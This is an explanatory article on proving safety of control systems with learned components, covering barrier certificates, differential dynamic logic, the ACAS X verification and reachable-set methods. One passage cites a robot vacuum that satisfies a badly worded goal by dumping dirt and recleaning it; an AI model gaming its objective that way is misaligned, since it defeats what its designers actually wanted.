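# Proving the safety of dynamical systems that contain learned components

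## What a safety proof says about a system and its surroundings

A dynamical system's state changes over time according to a stated rule, such as a differential equation or an update that a computer applies at every step. An engineer can model a car, an aircraft or a drug pump under automatic control as a dynamical system by writing down this rule. A safety proof shows mathematically that no behaviour the rule allows reaches a harmful state.

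*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier proofs of this kind for adaptive cruise control, a proposed aircraft collision-avoidance protocol, the European Train Control System and quadcopters. The models in such proofs are small, typically a few positions and velocities and a control rule that a person designed. Newer machines use a neural network for part of their work, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote line by line. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) mentions cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots. A proof about such a machine has to cover the neural network as well.

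### The parts of a controlled system

Fulton and colleagues use a teaching example in which a car approaches a stop sign. The car's state consists of the quantities that determine what can happen next: its position, speed and acceleration, and the time since the last control decision. The plant is the physical thing under control, as modeled. Here it is the moving car, whose position changes with its speed and whose speed changes with its acceleration.

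The controller is the software that sets the acceleration. In this example it can either brake at full force, which is always allowed, or accelerate, which is allowed only if a short calculation shows that the car could speed up until the next decision and still stop before the sign. The car then moves according to its equations for at most a fixed short interval before the controller decides again. The controller and plant form a closed loop because the controller's output changes the car's motion, and the car's new position and speed determine the controller's next output.

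The car is also a hybrid system, meaning its behaviour combines continuous motion with discrete switches. Its position and speed change smoothly, but it switches suddenly from accelerating to braking. A thermostat is a simpler example. The temperature of the room changes smoothly, but the heater is either on or off, and each setting has its own rule for how the temperature changes. A proof about a hybrid system has to cover the smooth motion within each setting and every possible order and timing of the switches.

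A safety property requires that the system never enter a specified set of unsafe states. For the car, these are all positions beyond the sign. For the thermostat, they might be all temperatures below freezing, where the pipes burst. The property must hold for every trajectory, meaning every sequence of states that can follow from an allowed starting state. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) gives the usual definition for systems that move in steps: a set of states, a smaller set of starting states, a rule that yields the next state from the present state and the controller's action, and an unsafe set that contains none of the starting states.

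A safety proof applies only to the starting states it assumes. Fulton and colleagues' theorem covers only cars that begin slowly enough, or far enough back, to brake in time. A car that starts one metre from the sign at motorway speed will run past it whatever the controller does, which does not contradict the theorem.

Avoiding harm is a modest requirement, since a car can meet it by never leaving its garage. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a system safe only if every trajectory avoids unsafe states and also reaches a goal.

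### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S does not, the procedure usually outputs a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. If S does, some tools also supply a certificate so that others can check the proof.

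A later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. S contains the camera, a neural network that detects objects in the image, the controller that applies the brakes, and the vehicle itself. E contains other vehicles, pedestrians, objects on the road, and the driver, even though the driver sits inside the car. Whoever builds the model chooses the boundary between S and E, so one team may put a component in S that another team puts in E. Φ is the requirement that the car keep a safe distance from everything else.

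All three inputs are mathematics that people wrote, and the result is a conditional statement that if the machine behaves as S describes and the surroundings stay within what E allows, then Φ holds. Daggitt and colleagues quote a classic theorem of this form about a car that steers along a straight road in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units, the car never leaves the road. The theorem has no time limit and involves no probability, and it covers every sequence of gusts within the bound, including sequences that have never occurred. If the wind shifts by 1.2 units in one unit of time, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, so the car may or may not leave the road.

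Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which a verified machine can still behave badly. The assumption about the environment may be false, or the machine may meet a formal requirement that was itself wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. They argue that no proof can catch this kind of mistake directly, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with.

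In the scheme of Seshia and colleagues, the machine may also differ from S, the model of the system. For example, brake pads wear, and a controller takes time to compute even if S treats it as instantaneous. So a reader told that a car has been proven safe can ask what S leaves out, what E rules out, and whether Φ is the property that the passengers care about.

### Two senses of "closed"

People who discuss these proofs use the word "closed" for two quite different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

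A closed loop is a controller and a plant analysed together, each acting on the other. Open-loop verification instead proves a relation between a network's inputs and outputs without a model of the plant. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise separates work on whether a trained network satisfies a specification from work on control systems whose specification concerns the plant's states. A proof that a braking network commands full braking whenever the distance reading falls below ten metres is an open-loop result. Whether the car stops in time depends on its speed and brakes, which appear only in a model of the plant.

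A system is closed if nothing acts on it except what its model includes. Suppose the thermostat's model covers the heater, the walls and any outdoor temperature between −10 and 35 degrees, and somebody puts a lamp next to the sensor. The sensor reads warm, the heater stays off, and on a cold night the pipes freeze. The loop was closed the whole time, since the heater still responded to the sensor and the room to the heater, but the system was not closed because the lamp acted on it and was not in the model.

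A closed system in this sense can still be affected by its surroundings, as long as the model includes every such influence. The crosswind theorem, for example, models the wind as an arbitrary sequence of gusts within a bound, and its proof assumes nothing else about the wind.

People have proved closed loops safe, but they disagree about whether anyone can write an environment model E that includes everything relevant that will act on a real machine, and how anyone would know. Seshia and colleagues give device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent as examples of software for which this is manageable, because the interface to the environment is well defined. For an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, they think it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. The later revision of their paper adds that a proof of unconditional safety is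 probably out of reach even if every problem of specification and verification is solved.

### Soundness, completeness and three verdicts

Nobody can specify exactly which gusts will hit a road, so the crosswind model allows every gust up to the bound. That makes it an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. The impossible behaviours don't invalidate a safety proof, because a proof that the car stays on the road in every modelled wind also covers every wind that can occur.

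A model that allows too many possible behaviors in a system's surroundings can prevent a safety proof. If a traffic model lets any driver swerve at any moment, it contains a possible collision for nearly every car on the road. Seshia and colleagues expect such models to produce so many spurious bug reports in city driving that verification becomes useless in practice.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. It is complete if it eventually produces a proof for every safe model and a counterexample for every unsafe one. Soundness without completeness is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. A program that always prints "safe" recognises every safe model, but it is worthless because it is unsound.

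Verification tools therefore return one of three verdicts: "verified" if the tool has found a proof, "falsified" if it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" if it has found neither, often because it ran out of time. An "unknown" is not even mild evidence of danger. It can come from a model that is safe but too large for the tool, or from bounds on the behaviour that are sound but too loose to settle the question, as Akinwande and colleagues say of one family of methods. A failure that shows up only in an over-approximation may be a behaviour the exact model cannot produce, so the verdict remains "unknown" until someone reproduces the failure in the exact model.

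The scoring rules of an annual contest for tools that check neural networks show how serious these outcomes are relative to one another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. This rule is sensible because checking one input is easy, while checking a proof of safety may not be. However, a faulty "verified" can go unnoticed if no rival tool finds the counterexample.

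Seshia and colleagues note that even for linear hybrid systems, a comparatively simple kind, it is undecidable whether the system can reach a given state, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Researchers therefore restrict themselves to classes of systems for which an algorithm exists, give up completeness, or give up soundness, and only the last of these loses the proof. Daggitt and colleagues describe some tools for neural networks that give up completeness to handle larger networks.

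A road test runs the real car from one starting state under one set of conditions, so a pass shows only that this one trajectory was safe. A proof covers infinitely many trajectories, but they are trajectories of a model, and the result may not hold for the real car if the model's equation for friction, for example, is wrong. A road test doesn't need that equation because the car is driven on a real road. However, a realistic amount of driving cannot establish very low failure rates, and Fulton and colleagues add that a purely statistical case has to start again after even a slight modification of the car. A modified controller also needs a new proof, but a computer can check that proof without a road test.

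### What a neural network computes, and where it sits

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. In the plainest design it consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that it receives by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common such function in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers by zero. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into

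$$\max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

where the table W holds the weights, the list b holds the constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The results become the input of the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that the network can also produce negative numbers.

A single unit might receive a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second, with weights −1 and 2 and a constant of 0. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second the sum is 10, and the unit outputs 10. At 50 metres and the same speed the sum is −10, and it outputs 0. The unit is active only when the car is fast for its distance. Few units in a trained network are this easy to interpret, because training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data or earn a high score, and nothing in that process keeps the individual weights meaningful to a person.

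Once training stops, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, so in principle its properties can be proved. In practice, its size and lack of structure make this difficult. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ (more than 10¹⁵) on-off patterns, and a proof must account for all that can occur. The later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes emergency-braking work that uses networks with up to 60 million parameters. Daggitt and colleagues stress that a mathematician also cannot divide the network into meaningful steps, because its internal values do not represent quantities such as distance or speed.

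A learned component can be used in several parts of a system. In perception, a network turns a camera image into the quantities a controller needs, such as the distance to the car ahead. Neither the images nor the process that produces them has a formal specification. No closed formula gives the image a camera will record in a given state, so *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a second trained network in place of the camera.

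In prediction, a learned model forecasts what other road users will do. Seshia and colleagues describe models of human drivers built from data from volunteers using driving simulators. Such a model is part of E, so the learned component is among the proof's assumptions. Seshia and colleagues insist that the model must also include any uncertainty in the learned numbers.

In control, the network itself sets the steering, the brakes or the dose. *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a friendly competition between tools for systems in which a network is the feedback controller in a closed loop. If a network replaces the hand-written controller in the crosswind example, Φ stays the same, but the old proof no longer works without some fact about the network's behaviour.

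The last place a network can appear is the certificate, a mathematical function on which the proof rests. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes work that trains networks to serve as certificates, using samples of the system's behaviour, and then has a solver check them against the full model. Such a network need not run in the car. If it was trained badly, the check fails, and the engineers get no proof rather than a false one.

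## Proofs without a time limit by invariants and barrier certificates

A proof without a time limit has to cover trajectories that never end, which no computer can follow all the way. An invariant makes following them unnecessary. It is a set of states that the system cannot leave, either through a control step or through continuous motion. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, no trajectory can ever reach an unsafe state.

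Finding the invariant set is the hard part. It usually has to be smaller than the set of all states that are not unsafe, because some of those states inevitably lead to unsafe ones. For example, the invariant must exclude the state where the car is one metre from the stop sign at motorway speed, since the car has not passed the sign yet but can no longer stop in time.

### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, describe the set by means of a function. The function C assigns a number to every state x, and the candidate invariant is the set of states where C(x) ≤ 0. The system moves according to x′ = f(x, d), where x′ is the rate of change of the state and d is a disturbance, such as wind, that may take any value within known bounds. C is a barrier certificate if

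$$
\begin{aligned}
C(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state } x,\\
C(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x,\\
\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x,d) &\le 0 && \text{for every state } x \text{ and every allowed } d.
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression in the last line is the rate at which C changes as the system moves. If C starts at or below zero and never increases, the system can't reach an unsafe state, because C is positive in every unsafe state. We can check that C never increases without solving the differential equation, because the rate depends only on the current state and disturbance.

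The proof needs all three conditions. Without the condition on starting states, a trajectory could begin on the same side of the barrier as the unsafe states. Without the condition on unsafe states, the function that is zero everywhere would count as a safety proof for every system. Without the condition on the rate, the requirements on C would not depend on how the system moves.

As a simple example, let x be the number of degrees by which a heated room differs from its target temperature. The heating reduces this difference at a rate of x degrees per hour, and draughts add or remove up to half a degree per hour, so x′ = −x + d with d between −½ and ½. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, and a difference of 2 degrees or more is unsafe. Let C = x² − 1, which is at most zero at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe states. Its rate of change is 2x(−x + d). At x = 1 or x = −1, where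 C is zero, this rate is at most −1, so the temperature always moves back to within 1 degree of the target.

Yet this C fails the third condition as written above. At x = 0.1 with d = 0.5, C increases at a rate of 0.08, which is harmless because the room is far from the barrier. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore also give a version that requires the rate to be at most zero only at states where C(x) = 0. Read literally, this is slightly too weak. If x′ = 1 and C = x³, the rate of change of C is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds. But the system still moves from −1 to 1, crossing the barrier. Requiring a strictly negative rate wherever C is zero rules out this case, and the room example satisfies this stricter condition.

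A barrier certificate for a hybrid system uses one function for each mode, such as "heater on" or "heater off". Each function needs to satisfy the rate condition only where its own mode is possible. If the old mode's function is at most zero just before a switch, the new mode's function must also be at most zero just after it. Without this condition, the system could jump across the barrier when it switches modes.

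*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* also covers random disturbances. In that case, the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, which is weaker than a proof that no trajectory reaches it.

### Safety is not stability

Edwards (2024), in *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, traces the barrier-certificate style of proof to Lyapunov's much older method for stability. A Lyapunov function is zero at an equilibrium and positive at the other states around it, and it decreases along every trajectory. Edwards compares it to energy that runs down until the system comes to rest at the equilibrium.

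A barrier certificate proves safety, which is different from stability. A drone that swings three metres sideways before settling at its hover point is stable, but it is unsafe if there is a wall two metres away. A car that weaves gently within its lane forever is safe even though it never settles. The certificate therefore needs no equilibrium, and its value inside the barrier doesn't have to fall towards a minimum.

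A Lyapunov function V gives a barrier certificate, V − c, if there is a level c such that all the starting states have V ≤ c and all the unsafe states have V > c. Since V decreases as the system runs, a system that starts with V ≤ c never reaches a state with V > c.

### Finding a certificate with sums of squares

Edwards notes that people historically built Lyapunov functions by hand, which took ingenuity and insight into the particular system. Sum-of-squares programming automates much of this work when the equations of motion and the candidate function are polynomials.

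Checking a certificate then means checking that certain polynomials are never negative. This is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a polynomial is never negative if it can be written as a sum of squares, as x² − 2xy + 2y² can be written as (x − y)² + y². A computer can search for such a decomposition efficiently by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices.

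For the heated room, the whole proof at the barrier fits on one line:

$$
-\frac{dC}{dt} \;-\; C \;-\; \left(\tfrac14 - d^2\right) \;=\; (x-d)^2 + \tfrac34 .
$$

Anyone can check it by multiplying out. The right-hand side is at least ¾, and ¼ − d² is never negative because d lies between −½ and ½. So when C is zero, it is falling at a rate of at least ¾ per hour.

In general, the engineer chooses the degree of C and leaves its coefficients unknown. The computer searches for coefficients, and for multipliers like the 1 in front of C above, that turn every condition into a sum of squares. If λ is the multiplier of C, the search enforces dC/dt ≤ −λC. A function that obeys this inequality cannot increase from zero to a positive value, so the search would reject the x³ example. The weakness in the printed theorem therefore does not affect certificates found this way.

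The product λC contains two unknowns, so semidefinite programming cannot solve the problem directly. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead fix one unknown, search for the other, and then swap. They test this on a system with three state variables that switches a controller on and off, aiming to prove that one variable never exceeds 5 in magnitude. For the same system, the proof covered disturbances of up to 0.005 with λ set to zero, up to 0.625 after the first swap, and up to the target of 1 after the second.

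Another of their examples shows the advantage of not following trajectories. The system has two state variables, and its starting set contains an unstable equilibrium. Trajectories that start near this point can stay there arbitrarily long before moving away, so a calculation that follows the motion for a fixed time can't determine exactly whether the system is safe. A certificate of degree four proved safety for every value of an uncertain parameter between 0.9 and 1.1.

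For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation needed for the search grows polynomially with the number of state variables. It also depends on the degree, and a safe system may have no certificate of a degree low enough for the search to be practical. Some researchers train neural networks as candidates instead.

### The braking car

Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² and brake at B = 8 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision every ε = 0.1 s. How large must the gap be before the controller may accelerate?

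Under full braking the car stops after v/B = 2.5 s. Its speed falls evenly from 20 m/s to zero, so it averages 10 m/s and covers 25 m. In symbols, the braking distance is v²/(2B).

The natural invariant is the set of states in which the gap is at least the braking distance. Braking preserves it: the gap shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance also shrinks at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant. In the form used above, the certificate is C = v²/(2B) − gap, and its rate of change under full braking is exactly zero. (At equality the car comes to rest just touching the obstacle, so a proof that rules out contact uses a strict inequality.)

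Now suppose the controller accelerates whenever the gap is at least 25 m. With the gap at exactly 25 m, it accelerates for one cycle. The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m, which leaves 22.99 m, and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 20.2²/16 = 25.50 m to stop. It brakes fully from the next decision onwards and still hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. A car that held its speed for that cycle would also crash, because it would have 23 m left and need 25 m to stop.

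So the controller has to allow for the distance covered during the cycle and for the higher speed at the end of it:

$$
\text{gap} \;\ge\; \varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2B}.
$$

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

$$
\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right) = 25 + 1.25 \times 2.01 \approx 27.51 \text{ m}.
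$$

The factor is 1.25 because each metre the car covers while accelerating uses up a metre of the gap and adds A/B, a quarter of a metre, to the braking distance.

At 20 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of at least 25 m, and the controller accelerates only if the gap is at least 27.51 m. That leaves the car room to brake at the end of the cycle. If the gap is smaller, the controller brakes, which preserves the invariant. The invariant therefore still holds at the next decision in either case, and so it holds for any number of decisions. The proof assumes that the car can brake at B = 8 m/s², which would not hold on a slippery road.

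### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate judges a controller that somebody has already designed. A control barrier function helps to choose the commands in the first place. The usual sign is the opposite one, so let h = −C, with h ≥ 0 in the invariant. The motion now depends on a command u, as in x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the invariant, at least one available command satisfies

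$$
\frac{dh}{dt} \;\ge\; -\alpha h,
$$

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. (The general definition replaces αh by an increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

For the car, h is the gap minus the braking distance, u is the acceleration, and dh/dt = −v(1 + u/B). The condition becomes

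$$
u \;\le\; B\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).
$$

Full braking, u = −B, always satisfies the condition. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, a gap of 60 m permits acceleration of up to 6 m/s². This is more than the car can manage, so a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² goes through unchanged. At 45 m the car cannot accelerate, at 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and at 25 m it must brake fully.

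A safety filter applies this rule to another controller's commands. It passes on any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. Because the inequality is linear in u, finding the nearest command is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. Engineers have used such filters for adaptive cruise control and walking robots.

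With α = 1, the filter starts braking much earlier than the 27.51 m rule, but gently at first. A larger α delays the braking. The inequality assumes that the command can change continuously, so a computer that holds each command for 0.1 s needs extra margin, for the same reason that 25 m was not enough above.

### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

The braking argument is short enough to check by hand, but a proof about a real controller can have many more variables and cases. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, explain how to write such proofs so that a computer can check them. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for statements about hybrid programs. A hybrid program can assign a value to a variable, test a condition, choose between alternatives, repeat a block any number of times, or let a differential equation run for a while. In outline, the safety statement for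 the car is

$$
\text{start} \rightarrow \left[\big((\text{accelerate} \cup \text{brake});\ \text{drive}\big)^{*}\right]\; p < o .
$$

Here p is the car's position and o the obstacle's. The symbol ∪ means that the controller may take either branch, and the accelerate branch begins with a test of the gap. The star means any number of repetitions, so the statement has no time limit. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the starting condition holds, then, the car is still short of the obstacle after every run.

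Fulton and Platzer's version also includes a bounded disturbance that can push the car forwards or backwards. The test covers the worst case by adding the largest forward push to A and subtracting it from B. For the car above, a push of up to 1 m/s² raises the required gap from 27.51 m to about 31.45 m.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic, a program that checks each step of the proofs people build in it. To prove a statement about a loop, the user can supply an invariant and show that the starting condition implies it, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety property. No algorithm can decide every statement of this kind, so users combine their own ideas with automated search. For the car, the user supplies the idea that the gap must exceed the braking distance, and most of the remaining proof is arithmetic.

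### ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a much larger test of the method. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. ACAS X gives pilots instructions to change or hold vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb", but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This means keeping other aircraft out of a flat, puck-shaped region around the pilot's own.

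The advice comes from a large table of scores. Its designers computed the scores by optimisation over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. They therefore accepted some risk in exchange for fewer alarms, and no simple rule such as the braking formula describes the scores.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) judged the table too large for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, they instead worked out, for each advisory, the positions and speeds at which following it is certain to prevent a near collision, then compared these safe regions with the table.

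Their model contains the pilot's own aircraft and one intruder. Both fly straight as seen from above, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot may take up to a set time to respond, typically 5 seconds, and may climb or descend during that time within a limit on acceleration. After that, she accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a minimum rate, typically a quarter of gravity. The proof covers every response that meets this minimum, including stronger ones.

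For a climb advisory, the worst case is the lowest flight path that still complies. If the pilot responds at once, this path is a parabola until the aircraft reaches the advised speed and a straight line afterwards. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder in feet, s the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, and H(t) the height that the pilot's aircraft has gained relative to the intruder after t seconds on the lowest path. In a head-on encounter, the intruder is in the safe region if

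$$
|r - st| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h < H(t) - 100 \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0 .
$$

At each moment the intruder is either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. Every other compliant path runs higher, so it leaves more room. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that if every advisory satisfies its condition when ACAS X issues it, no near collision happens in the model, however many advisories follow one another. They also derived an equivalent formula without the "for every t" quantifier, because they needed to evaluate the condition billions of times.

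In an earlier conference paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the safe regions with a July 2014 version of the table, at 4,461,600 states in which the aircraft approach head-on. The table's advice failed the condition in 44,306 of them, about 1%. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

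In one failure, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. If neither changes course, the intruder passes about 560 feet below. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once, at a quarter of gravity, passes within about 30 feet of the intruder's height unless a later advisory intervenes. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already addressing it.

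The 2016 comparison used the next version of the table, with more than 648 billion stored states, and took about 8 days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. Among the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion in which the table's advice failed the condition but another advisory would have met it. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms. ACAS X often gives mild advice early and strengthens it later, but the condition requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever.

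The researchers therefore called an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They proved a sufficient condition for this as well and checked the table again under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The number of failures with a provable alternative fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the combination. In one such failure, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute below an intruder that is descending at 3,000, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory that ACAS X can issue later, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to escape, but an immediate "do not descend" advisory would have worked.

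Some of the failing advisories may be harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A pass at every stored state would not prove the table safe either, because in flight ACAS X interpolates between stored states, and the comparison did not check the values in between. The comparison is therefore a very thorough test of the table against the regions that were proved safe.

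The proof also depends on the straight flight paths. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, defend this assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. They acknowledge that it excludes intruders that turn or follow their own collision-avoidance system, and that the model gives the pilot's aircraft the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that such severe restrictions on the intruder limit how useful the earlier guarantees are in real airspace. Their own proofs treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can make decisions.

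## Proofs for a limited time by reachable sets

For many systems, nobody has found a suitable invariant. Reachability analysis doesn't need one, but it proves only that the system stays safe for a fixed time, such as the length of one lane change. It uses the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its starting states within that time. Most nonlinear equations of motion have no exact solution in a usable form, so a computer builds an over-approximation that encloses the reachable set, working in short time steps.

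### Computing a flowpipe

For each step, a reachability tool computes a set that encloses every state the system can pass through during the step, and checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe set. It then computes a set, usually smaller, that encloses every state possible at the end of the step, and starts the next step from that set. The sets that cover whole steps form a flowpipe, a tube around all the trajectories. If the flowpipe doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the model is safe until the end of the last step.

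Checking only the end of each time step would be unsound. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so it could hit and pass a pedestrian between two checks.

The heated room from the earlier example is x degrees from its target and follows x′ = −x + d, with draughts d between −½ and ½. It starts within 1 degree of the target, and 2 degrees away is unsafe. To enclose x over the first 0.1 hours, a tool can guess a range and then check it. If the guess is that x stays between −1.2 and 1.2, then inside that range x changes by at most 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 degrees per hour, or 0.17 degrees during the step, so the room stays within 1.17 degrees of its target. The guess is correct because x would have to pass 1.17 before leaving the range, and it cannot do that while still inside the range. A guess of 1.1 fails this check because it gives a bound of 1.16, which is outside the guessed range.

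If the tool carried on in the same way from the range of 1.17 degrees, the enclosure would pass 2 degrees in the fifth step, even with the best possible guess at every step. The room itself never leaves the range of 1 degree. The enclosure grows too much because the calculation adds the fastest possible warming to the warmest possible start, although the room warms fastest when it is cold.

A better method tracks how the end of the step depends on its start. After 0.1 hours, x is 0.9 times its starting value plus an error of at most 0.06, which covers the draughts and the change in x during the step. The range therefore shrinks from 1 degree to 0.96. Since the room is back inside its set of starting states, the same calculation applies to every later step, so here the flowpipe also happens to give a proof without a time limit.

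*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version of guess-and-check in the tool JuliaReach. The tool first computes a polynomial that approximates the solution, with no guarantee about its error. It then picks an error bound and tests it much as above. If the test fails, it enlarges the bound or shortens the step.

### What each kind of set loses

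A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of states, so each tool uses only certain shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Boxes take little computation, but they lose every relation between the variables. Suppose cars leave the same point at constant speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. After one second, each car's distance in metres equals its speed in metres per second, so the possible states form a line segment. The box around that segment also includes impossible states, such as a car that has covered 20 metres at 10 m/s.

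A zonotope keeps linear relations. It consists of a centre c and a list of line segments g₁, …, gₘ, called generators, and contains all the points

$$
c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 .
$$

For the cars, the centre (15, 15) and the single generator (5, 5) describe the segment exactly. If the system's update is linear, the tool multiplies the centre and the generators by the update matrix and loses no precision. A new disturbance adds generators, so tools limit their number by replacing the surplus ones with a few that enclose them, which loses some precision. A zonotope has flat sides and is symmetric about its centre, so it can only enclose a curved set loosely. In a hybrid system, the part of a zonotope that has crossed a switching boundary is usually not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a new one.

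A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error, so it can represent curved sets. The formula for the heated room, 0.9 times the starting value plus an error between −0.06 and 0.06, is a Taylor model of order one. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) gives rules for adding and multiplying such models. In a product, terms above the chosen order go into the error interval, where their dependence on the starting state is lost, as in a box. Raising the order preserves more of this dependence but takes more computation. A polynomial of order four has 330 coefficients in 7 variables and 3,876 in 15.

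Researchers have also combined these shapes. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) uses polynomial zonotopes, which generalise Taylor models. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) adds yes-or-no variables to zonotopes, so that one object can describe a set with dents or separate pieces. The memory this method needs for the reachable set grows only linearly with time.

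### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° around the origin at every step, and its starting states form an upright square. The true set of states is always a square of the same size. A tool that uses upright boxes has to enclose the rotated square in a box as wide as the square's diagonal, which is √2 times its side. At the next step, the tool rotates the whole box, including corners that no trajectory reaches, and encloses the result in a new box that is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the square.

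This growth is called the wrapping effect. Shorter steps, the usual remedy for numerical errors, make it worse. With sixteen steps of 22.5°, the box ends up 72 times too wide after a full turn, and as the steps get shorter the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. A zonotope avoids the problem because its generators turn with the set.

Suppose that a state is unsafe if its first coordinate is 5 or more. No reachable state is more than 1.42 from the origin, so the system is safe. But the box extends to 4 after four steps and to 5.66 after five. At that point it overlaps the unsafe set. Since the overlap may contain only unreachable states, the tool has to return "unknown".

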